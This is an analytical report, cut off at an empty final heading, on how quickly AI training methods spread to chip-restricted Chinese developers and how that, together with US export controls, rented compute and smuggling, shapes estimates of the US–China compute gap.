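# How fast AI methods spread to developers short of chips, and what that means for estimates of the compute gap

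## Chips, methods and export controls: the background

If a country short of AI chips suddenly got many more, how far would its developers catch up with the leaders? The question comes up mainly about China. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, whose models trail the best American ones. These companies have fewer chips, and they may also learn later than the leaders how to get the most out of each chip, because the leading companies keep many of their training methods secret. A large delivery of chips would make up for the shortage but would do much less, at least at first, to supply the missing know-how.

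The value of extra chips to a developer that is short of them depends on how fast methods spread, through papers, published models, people who change jobs, and theft. Suppose a developer has a tenth of the leader's chips. If it knows everything the leader knows about training, ten times as many chips would put it level with the leader. If its methods are so poor that it needs three chips to do what the leader does with one, the same increase would give it the equivalent of only a third of the leader's chips. The two cases can look alike from outside, because in both a developer with few chips releases models that lag.

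The leading developers at the end of 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American. Compute-restricted developers are those that trail because law or supply limits their access to advanced chips. Most are Chinese, and the best known are DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI.

### What developers use chips for

Compute means the processing power that a developer can use for research, training and running models, whether it owns the chips or rents time on someone else's. AI chips perform far more calculations at once than ordinary processors do. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains that only a few companies can make these chips, which also need a special fast memory that is scarce. According to International Energy Agency figures cited in the same article, five large technology companies made more than $400 billion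 of capital investments in 2025, and the agency expected a further rise of 75% in 2026.

Training is the best-known use. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts text well or solves tasks. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H200 chips, working in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of their rated speed, would finish in about two and a half weeks. The largest training runs use many times more operations.

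Before a large training run, researchers test candidate methods on smaller models, and most of them fail. This use of compute is easy to overlook, but it means that a developer with few chips can test fewer ideas and so discovers fewer methods of its own. Copying a method that another developer has already tested saves the compute that would have gone into the failed experiments.

Developers also need chips for inference, which means running a finished model. The most familiar example is a chatbot answering a question, but developers also do a lot of inference in-house, such as when a model writes training material for its successor. Serving customers, running experiments and training models all use the same chips, so two developers with equal stocks can put quite different amounts into training. A company with many paying users may have less left for training than you would expect from its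 total.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer's methods get from each unit of compute. Suppose a developer trains a model on 3,000 chips for a month, and the model reaches a certain score on a mathematics test. A year later, with better methods, the developer reaches the same score with 1,000 chips in a month. This takes a third of the compute, so the developer's algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

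Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If the developer in the example goes back to using all 3,000 chips, it has the effective compute of 9,000 chips under the old methods. A company's effective compute can only be measured relative to a particular developer's or year's methods, whose efficiency is set to 1.

A method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer without the method would have to multiply its compute to get the same improvement. If a method lets a developer reach a given score with a third of the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 3. To measure this gain, researchers train models of several sizes with and without the method and compare how much compute each version needs for the same result.

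These numbers are less reliable than they look. A data filter with a gain of 2 and an optimizer with a gain of 3 multiply to 6 only if their savings don't overlap. Each gain is also measured on a particular test, so a method could have a gain of 3 on programming and very little on general knowledge. The gain from a scale-dependent method grows as a developer uses more compute, so such a method may look hardly worth using in a small experiment. A single figure for a company's algorithmic efficiency averages over all these differences, but it is still the best available way to put chips and know-how on one scale.

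### What counts as a method

A method here is anything a developer knows how to do that gets more capability out of the same chips. One example is a model's architecture, the plan by which its layers process information. In a "mixture of experts" architecture, each token passes through only a small share of the network's parameters, so the model can have far more parameters than it uses for any one token. Another example is the optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors on each batch of text into changes to its weights. A better optimizer reaches the same accuracy in fewer steps. A third is the data recipe, which covers the choice of texts, how the developer filters them, their proportions and order, and how much of the material comes from other models.

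After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at tasks such as proving a theorem or repairing a program, a checker scores the attempts, and training reinforces the behavior that led to the successful ones. The recipe for this stage includes the choice of tasks, the scoring method, and many techniques for keeping long runs stable. Most of the chip time in this stage can go to inference, because the model has to generate the attempts before the checker can score them.

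Low-precision training and cluster software get more computation out of the chips a developer already has. Low-precision training stores numbers in fewer bits, such as 8 instead of 16. Chips that support the shorter format do roughly twice as many operations per second in it, but the developer has to keep rounding errors from spoiling the result. Cluster software divides the work among thousands of chips and reduces the time they spend waiting for one another. If better software raises a developer's chips from 30% of their rated speed to 45%, the developer gets 50% more computation without buying more chips.

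The gain from cluster software counts as compute if one measures the operations that chips actually perform, and as an improvement in methods if one measures the number of chips and their rated power. The second convention suits the question about a sudden supply of chips, because a delivery brings hardware with its rated power but not the skill to run ten thousand chips together.

### Weights and distillation

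A developer can also get capability from someone else's model without learning the method behind it, usually by obtaining the model's weights. Open weights are a trained model's parameters, published for anyone to download. A developer who has them can run the model and train it further for a new purpose. DeepSeek, Alibaba and several other Chinese developers publish open weights, while the leading American developers do not publish the weights of their strongest models.

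A model's weights reveal only some of the methods used to build it. They reveal the architecture, because nobody could run the model without knowing how its parts fit together, but they reveal very little about the data recipe and nothing about failed experiments. Developers who publish weights often publish a technical report too, and a competitor can learn far more from a candid report than from the weights. This matters when estimating the effect of a chip delivery, because a company that has copied a rival's weights has only that one model, which doesn't improve after the copy, unless it also learns the rival's methods and can use the new chips to train a better one.

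Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The weaker "student" model learns to imitate the answers of the "teacher", and sometimes its written reasoning too. Leading developers distill their own large, expensive models into smaller, cheaper ones. An outsider can distill a closed model by paying for access to it, without seeing its weights, though the companies' terms of service generally forbid using the outputs to build a competitor. Distillation saves compute because the teacher has already done the computationally intensive search for good answers.

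Distillation does not pass on the methods used to develop the teacher model. A developer that relies on it heavily may score close to the leaders on published tests but be unable to overtake them, and more chips would then help it less than its scores suggest. How far this describes any actual Chinese developer is disputed, but the possibility is a reason not to infer a company's knowledge of methods from the quality of its models alone.

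### The export controls in December 2026

American controls on AI chips date from October 7, 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, issued a rule on advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. The rule covered a chip only if it was fast and also had fast connections to other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, responded with versions for China that had slower connections. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by dropping the test of connection speed. Since November 2023 exporters have also needed a license to supply a Chinese company's subsidiaries abroad, which BIS restated this May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

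Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed applications to sell advanced AI chips to China under a "presumption of denial", and in practice refused them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200, a Hopper-generation chip, and chips of similar or lower performance to case-by-case review. Chips from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, stayed under the presumption of denial. The conditions for export are strict: an independent American laboratory must test each shipment, exports must not delay orders from US customers, and total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American users have received.

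US approval of chip sales to China has led to limited sales so far. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. Nvidia then stopped shipping, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

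One obstacle is the Chinese government, which has restricted imports of the H200 because it wants the country to depend less on American technology. Several large internet companies received about 10,000 of the chips each. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed people who said about 600,000 more are in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. If the quarter's $2.4 billion had paid for all of them, the price would have been $4,000 apiece, far below what an H200 costs, so either Nvidia booked most of the sales at another time or the stockpile is smaller than the sources believe. If the report is even roughly right, though, a sudden infusion of chips is a real possibility. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips have apparently left US territory for good, and Beijing is now holding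 them up.

The latest change to American export controls concerns rented compute. A Chinese developer that cannot import a chip can often use one over the internet, for example in a Malaysian data center. In mid-November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule intended to stop companies from getting around the controls through third countries in this way (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Since November 19, exporters have needed a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per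 second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 rates at about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s across all of an operator's linked sites, a tiny number by the standards of frontier training.

Data centers that already sold Chinese companies more than this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying American-owned company. Nobody can yet know how much rented compute Chinese developers will lose, because BIS may grant licenses and is taking public comments until January 19.

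Smuggling adds an unknown amount to the computing power Chinese companies can use. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded before a Senate committee on December 3 that smugglers have probably diverted some of the company's chips, according to the Associated Press' *Jensen Huang concedes that computers with Nvidia's chips have been improperly diverted* (2026).

All these rules control hardware and access to it. The government also once tried to control trained models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a separate control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, but not on open weights. BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the category for weights, as Morrison Foerster notes. Chinese researchers who may not buy Blackwell chips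 can still read any paper an American laboratory publishes.

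## Splitting the gap into a chip part and a method part

The leader's advantage in effective compute is its advantage in compute multiplied by its advantage in methods. The compute advantage, R, is the leader's compute divided by the restricted developer's, and outsiders can try to estimate it by counting chips. The methods advantage is how many times more capability the leader gets from each unit of compute. This is harder to observe because outsiders can't inspect a company's training recipe. But if the restricted developer now uses the methods the leader used a year ago, the methods advantage equals the leader's progress in methods over that year.

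### The formula and its assumptions

Call the rate of frontier algorithmic progress g: the factor by which the leader's algorithmic efficiency grows in a year. Call the diffusion lag τ: the time, in years, between the leader's first use of a method and a restricted developer's working use of it. Over the lag, the leader's efficiency grows by a factor of g^τ. With g = 3 and a lag of half a year, this method factor is the square root of 3, or about 1.7. The whole gap in effective compute is then

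gap = R × g^τ

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and each part then has a definite share:

ln(gap) = ln R + τ ln g

chip share = ln R ÷ (ln R + τ ln g)

Each cause's share of the plain ratio would depend on which cause is removed first. For example, if the leader has ten times the compute and methods three times as efficient, the gap is 30. Equalizing chips first cuts the gap from 30 to 3, so chips seem to account for nearly all of it. Equalizing methods first cuts it from 30 to 10, so chips account only for the remaining drop from 10 to 1. On a logarithmic scale, chips account for 68% of the gap in either order.

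The formula is a simplification made for this estimate. It assumes that all methods spread with the same lag, but a published architecture may spread in weeks and a secret data recipe may never spread. It also assumes that the restricted developer only adopts methods from others, so it overstates the gap when that developer has good methods of its own. DeepSeek is one such developer. The final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, according to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025).

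Another assumption is that gains multiply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured improvements one at a time and then all together. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the combined gain was only 7.9-fold. A value of g therefore has to come from comparing whole training recipes, because multiplying the gains from individual tricks would give too high a figure. Finally, the formula assumes equal gains at every scale, but Josephson found that the biggest historical improvements gave their full benefit only to developers with a lot of compute.

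With R = 10 and g = 3, the formula gives these results:

| Diffusion lag | Method factor | Total gap | Share due to chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 13 | 89% |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 17 | 81% |
| 12 months | 3 | 30 | 68% |
| 24 months | 9 | 90 | 51% |

Even with a two-year lag, chips account for slightly more than half of the gap, because the tenfold disadvantage in compute is larger than the ninefold disadvantage in methods.

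How short must the lag be for chips to make up at least 90% of the gap? For that, ln R has to be at least nine times τ ln g, so the longest permissible lag is

τ = ln R ÷ (9 ln g)

With R = 10 and g = 3, the threshold is 2.303 ÷ (9 × 1.099), or 0.233 years, which is about 2.8 months. With g = 10, it is one-ninth of a year, or about 1.3 months. Either way, the method factor at the threshold is about 1.29, so the restricted developer gets a little over three-quarters of the leader's efficiency from each chip. Changing R has a fairly modest effect. With g = 3, the threshold is 2.0 months if R is 5 and 3.6 months if R is 20.

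If the gap is "nearly all chips", methods must therefore spread within a few months. The exact number of months depends on g.

### Where the threefold figure comes from

The usual value for g, about 3, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected the size, amount of training text, date and loss of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on the same collections of text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

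Their starting point was a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from size and data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the part of the loss that no model can avoid. The other letters are constants to fit. Ho and colleagues then let each parameter and token count for more every year, at a constant exponential rate. If a 2020 model had a lower loss than a 2016 model with the same size and training data, they attributed the difference to better methods. Since training compute is roughly 6ND, the growth rates of "effective" parameters and "effective" data add to give the growth rate of effective compute.

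The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8-fold a year. Ho and colleagues give a median halving time of 8.4 months with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3, so the annual gain could be anywhere from about 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. At R = 10, the lag at which chips make up 90% of the gap would be between 1.7 and 5.3 months.

If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, methods improved by a factor of about 22,000. The compute used in large training runs grew roughly a millionfold over the same period, which is about 58% of the combined growth on the logarithmic scale used above.

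The estimate is a limited guide to the present gap, mostly for reasons that Ho and colleagues point out themselves. It covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning. It is also an average over many years, which makes it a poor guide to any short period, because methods improve in jumps. The largest jump in the data is the Transformer, the architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all language models now use. Ho and colleagues put its compute-equivalent gain at about 7, or nearly two years of average progress. A developer six months behind when the leader adopted the Transformer would have faced a method factor of 7 or more, while the same lag in a quiet period might have meant a factor barely above 1.

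### Why the figure may be too high

Compute and methods improved together over the decade, often in the same models, so a statistical fit can easily count gains from scale as gains from methods. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. Whitfill later argued, in a criticism cited by Gundlach and colleagues, that correcting for this bias might cut the 22,000-fold total to roughly a tenth of its size.

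Gundlach and colleagues studied the same question experimentally. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period, and found that most of these innovations saved less than half the compute. All the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM networks to the Transformer, together gave the 7.9-fold gain mentioned above. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data, tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts designs raised the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000.

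Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at one loss level and 29-fold at a lower one that took more compute to reach. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the advantage was several hundredfold. With everything included, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. This is a very long extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Changing the measured difference between the two architectures' scaling rates by 25% moves the total to anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, but the yearly gain still ranges only from 1.8- to 2.6-fold.

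For the gap between two present-day developers, the choice of baseline matters more than the exact number. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the last but with no new methods. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. American and Chinese developers both use Transformers already, so the gap between them comes from progress made since the restricted developer's current methods were new. A growth rate measured from 2012 partly reflects an advance that both sides have long had.

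*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) takes this furthest. It estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, excluding the Transformer, have raised compute efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. If g were only 1.3, chips would still account for 90% of a tenfold compute gap, even with a lag of almost a year.

But the 30% figure leaves out better training data and better use of the hardware, which both count as methods here. Byrnes's own check on the argument includes them. Andrej Karpathy's small open model nanochat matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, for $73 of training instead of about $43,000, a 600-fold saving in seven years. Byrnes guesses that this divides into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from optimizing the software and 8-fold from data. Without the hardware, that leaves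 a factor of 100 in seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Byrnes disclaims any expertise in training language models, but this rough estimate is close to the 2.1-fold that Gundlach and colleagues calculated in a different way.

Two other well-known figures seem to support a value of 3 or more, but neither measures quite the same thing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that some of this is double counting. When a company buys more chips, its software may at first keep them less busy. If engineers then restore the old level of use, the company can count that as a gain in methods, even though it has already counted the new chips in full. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found an improvement of about threefold a year, but in the efficiency of inference, based on what it costs to run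 models on benchmarks. Byrnes attributes most of that improvement to the distillation of large models into small ones, which does not make the best models any cheaper to train.

For pretraining up to about 2025, a g between 2 and 3 fits the evidence better than 3 or more. Gains from reinforcement learning come on top of that. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, was worth about ten times as much pretraining compute, although these models also cost more to run. Averaging that jump over two or three years gives a much higher g for the period than the pretraining studies do.

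### OpenAI's loss curve and the speed-up of 2026

The newest evidence comes from OpenAI, whose chief scientist published the pretraining losses of its models on November 22, 2026 (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the numbers for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 base models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026. After a break in the trend in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how the trend is fitted, and METR's range is roughly four to ten times, according to the Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

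A slope seven times as steep implies that effective compute is doubling about seven times as often, not that g has grown sevenfold. This is because on a scaling law, over a small range, loss falls by nearly equal steps each time effective compute doubles. If effective compute had been doubling once a year, it would now be growing 128-fold a year. But effective compute includes chips, and the loss curve alone can't distinguish larger training runs from better methods. Separating the two would require knowing how much compute went into each of the 13 models.

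Much of the break may have a fairly mundane explanation. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and used many more chips, all within a few months. gw offers this as the default explanation but does not claim to have proved it.

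Anthropic's data fit that account reasonably well. On December 4, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies used different test data, so nobody can compare their loss levels directly. But g describes the frontier as a whole, so if part of OpenAI's spurt was catching up with Anthropic in pretraining, that part should not count toward g.

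Some observers doubt the measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort the comparison, and that the held-out sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely. The post also quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity as Tenobrus, who thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from gains in compute efficiency rather than more compute. That would mean a higher g, but it is one insider's impression.

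Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what happens after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz reads the curve as showing that pretraining hardly improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, a period of almost three years in which OpenAI's models became much more capable. Methods therefore kept improving during the flat stretch before 2026, and the contrast between the two slopes exaggerates how much overall progress has sped up.

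Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the progress that loss misses. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, from its release date and its base model's loss. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The open-weight frontier rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of its pace (52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%) came from something other than better text prediction. Much of this must be better reinforcement learning, but some may be more compute spent on it, so the 52% is not a pure measure of methods either. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text instead of code, which is some reassurance about OpenAI's choice of test data.

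If g had jumped in February 2026, one would expect capability scores to have started rising faster too. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's index nor METR's own shows a break at that time. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, so benchmark scores and loss can diverge for a while. Epoch's index does show earlier breaks. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the writer nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same one-time gain later, rather than the frontier accelerating twice.

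Better evidence exists, but it is private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that its rivals don't yet have some of what it knows, which is weak evidence that the lag is not zero. The redactions also mean that any current estimate of g from outside the companies is partly a guess.

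### A faster leader and a fixed lag

The formula depends on how much the leader has improved during the lag, not on the average since 2012. If the restricted developer is six months behind, only the leader's last six months matter. A recent acceleration can therefore change the split quickly, even if it hardly shows in the long-run trend.

For a compute ratio of 10, different rates of progress give these results:

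| Annual progress (g) | Basis | Longest lag with a 90% chip share | Chip share at a 6-month lag | Chip share at a 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Byrnes, core learning algorithm only | 11.7 months | 95% | 90% |
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 4.1 months | 86% | 76% |
| 3 | Rounded from Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.8 months | 81% | 68% |
| 10 | Hypothetical acceleration | 1.3 months | 67% | 50% |

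If a restricted developer stays six months behind while the leader's progress speeds up from 3-fold to 10-fold a year, the method factor rises from 1.7 to 3.2 and the total gap from 17 to 32, even though neither side's share of the world's chips has changed. To keep the method factor at 1.7, the restricted developer would have to cut its lag from six months to less than three.

With a longer lag, the effect takes time to build up. If progress had jumped from 3-fold to 10-fold a year in February 2026, a developer twelve months behind in December 2026 would be missing two months of progress at the old rate and ten at the new one. Its method factor would be 3^(2/12) × 10^(10/12), or about 8, and would reach 10 in February 2027 if the lag and the new rate held.

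No published work so far establishes a g of 10, and the capability indexes are evidence against it, because they kept rising in 2026 without a visible break in trend. But the leading companies keep more of their methods private than they did a few years ago, and AI does a growing share of their research. If that research speeds up and the lag does not shrink enough to compensate, methods will account for more of a restricted developer's deficit, and the same delivery of chips will close a smaller share of the deficit.

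## Measuring the compute ratio

Published estimates of the compute ratio R, the other number in the formula, put the American advantage over China anywhere from about 3.5 to 100. The range is this wide even though R should be easier to measure than the pace of secret research, since chips are physical goods. Much of the spread comes from differences in what people choose to count.

Pilz and Khan's study of December 2026 shows how the ratio depends on the way one counts the same chips. They project that at the end of 2026 the top five American developers will have an average of about 1.37 million B300-equivalents each, and the top five Chinese developers about 130,000. That is a ratio of about 10, with an 80% interval from 6 to 18. For all compute, the ratio is about 8 by the home country of the user and about 11 by the location of the chips. For the top five developers on each side, the ratio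 of memory bandwidth is about 6.

### Converting chips to a common unit

A B300-equivalent is the processing power of one B300, a recent Nvidia Blackwell chip. Developers own a mixture of old and new chips from several makers, so a plain count of chips would be a poor measure of their computing power. A chip's value in B300-equivalents is its rated speed divided by the B300's. The ratings below come from *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Speed is in trillions of 16-bit operations per second, and memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, is in gigabytes per second.

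| Chip | Speed | B300-equivalents by speed | Memory bandwidth | B300-equivalents by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 2,500 | 1.00 | 8,000 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 0.90 | 8,000 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 0.40 | 3,300 | 0.41 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 0.30 | 3,200 | 0.40 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 376 | 0.15 | 1,600 | 0.20 |

At these rates, the average top Chinese developer's 130,000 B300-equivalents are worth about 330,000 H100s or 430,000 of Huawei's 910Cs.

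Bandwidth matters because a model generates its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. A chip that calculates fast but reads slowly spends much of that time idle. Training processes many tokens together and does more calculation per read, so calculation speed is more often the limit. Chinese developers do better on bandwidth partly because of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier export rules. The H20 performs about 148 trillion operations per second, 0.06 of a B300's speed, but its bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes per second, half that of a B300. A million H20s would therefore count as 59,000 B300-equivalents by calculation speed and 500,000 by bandwidth.

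The 910C also looks better by bandwidth, but not by enough to explain Pilz and Khan's result. If every Chinese chip were a 910C and every American chip a B300, switching to bandwidth would lower the ratio only from 10.5 to 7.9. Other chips must account for the rest of the fall to 6, and the H20 is probably one of them. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, mostly H20s and H800s, while Huawei made about 200,000 910Bs.

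The speed ratio between two chips depends on the number format. Nvidia's B300 is 3.3 times as fast as Huawei's 910C in 16-bit arithmetic, but *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), describes the best American chips as about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. Total processing performance, the export rules' measure of speed multiplied by bits, could account for the higher figure. Nvidia rates the B300 at 15,000 trillion operations per second in a 4-bit format, which gives 60,000 units, compared with about 12,000 for the 910C at 16 bits. Developers get that fivefold advantage only for work that tolerates 4-bit numbers, mainly inference. CFR expects the lead per chip to reach seventeenfold by 2027, so the choice of format will matter more as American companies replace older chips.

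Rated speed also overstates how useful Huawei's chips are for training, because it doesn't reflect the quality of their software. Blablová and Rahman report that developers find CANN, Huawei's software for programming its chips, unstable and poorly documented. All of Huawei's own publicly disclosed training runs used a few thousand chips at most. ByteDance and Tencent planned to run finished models on Huawei chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training. The convention adopted earlier counts poor use of hardware as a weakness in methods, but this weakness comes with the chip. A developer that received Nvidia hardware would also get Nvidia's mature software, and the problem would largely disappear. A ratio of rated speeds therefore slightly understates how much of the deficit a delivery of Nvidia chips could remove.

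### Owner, user or location

If an American cloud company buys a chip, installs it in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer, the chip counts as American by owner, Chinese by user and Malaysian by location.

Chip ownership is a poor measure of how much compute an individual developer has. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) own more than 70% of the world's AI compute. Google alone owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s. All but Meta are major cloud companies that rent some of their chips to others, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Counting only the chips a developer owns would therefore greatly understate the compute available to two of the three leading developers.

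The choice matters even more for China. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, China is projected to own less than 5% as much compute as the United States in 2026, a US-to-China ratio of more than 20. The same post says that H200 licenses reportedly cap each Chinese customer at 75,000 chips, or about 30,000 B300-equivalents, while renting had no such cap, even for Blackwell chips. It treats the rented amount as unknown.

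Pilz and Khan's ratios of American to Chinese compute, 11 by location and 8 by user, give a rough idea of how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. If American companies use about as much compute as there is in the United States, Chinese companies use nearly 40% more than there is in China (11 ÷ 8 = 1.375). Rental on that scale can't explain the whole difference between the ratio of more than 20 by ownership and the ratio of 8 by user. To explain it all, Chinese companies would have to rent more compute from American owners than they own. The two estimates probably also treat smuggled chips differently.

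Rented compute is also the part most exposed to policy. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the Bureau of Industry and Security was mapping how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips overseas, after Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. The rule on remote access followed in November. Under the same assumption as before, losing all foreign compute would raise the ratio by user from 8 back to 11, although no chip had moved. Because existing data centers have a grace period, much of the effect would come after the date of the projection.

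A count by location could overstate Chinese developers' compute by including the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, which no developer can use until Beijing lets them in. If there are really 600,000 of them, they amount to about 240,000 B300-equivalents, more than a third of the combined total that Pilz and Khan project for the top five Chinese developers. R should exclude these chips for now because it is meant to measure what developers can use.

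### Smuggled chips

There is no official count of smuggled chips, so estimates rely on indirect evidence. In work listed on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, Isabel Juniewicz estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Part of the evidence is a mismatch in trade data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

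Other recent figures use different units. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. A ChinaTechNews commentary, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), puts the value at $10 billion. Both figures can be converted to chip counts using data on xAI's Colossus, the largest system in March 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that Colossus had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 megawatts, which is $35,000 and 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At those rates, 1.5 gigawatts is about a million chips and $10 billion is fewer than 300,000. The conversion is crude, because smuggled chips sell at a markup and newer ones use more power, but the results fall near the upper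 and lower parts of Juniewicz's range, respectively.

Suppose R is 8 at the national level and smuggled chips make up a third of the Chinese total. Leaving them out raises R to 12. Using Juniewicz's low estimate of smuggling instead gives 9.8, and the high estimate gives 5.4. Uncertainty about smuggling alone could therefore change R by a factor of 1.8 between the low and high estimates, compared with a factor of 3 across Pilz and Khan's whole interval.

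### Countries and companies

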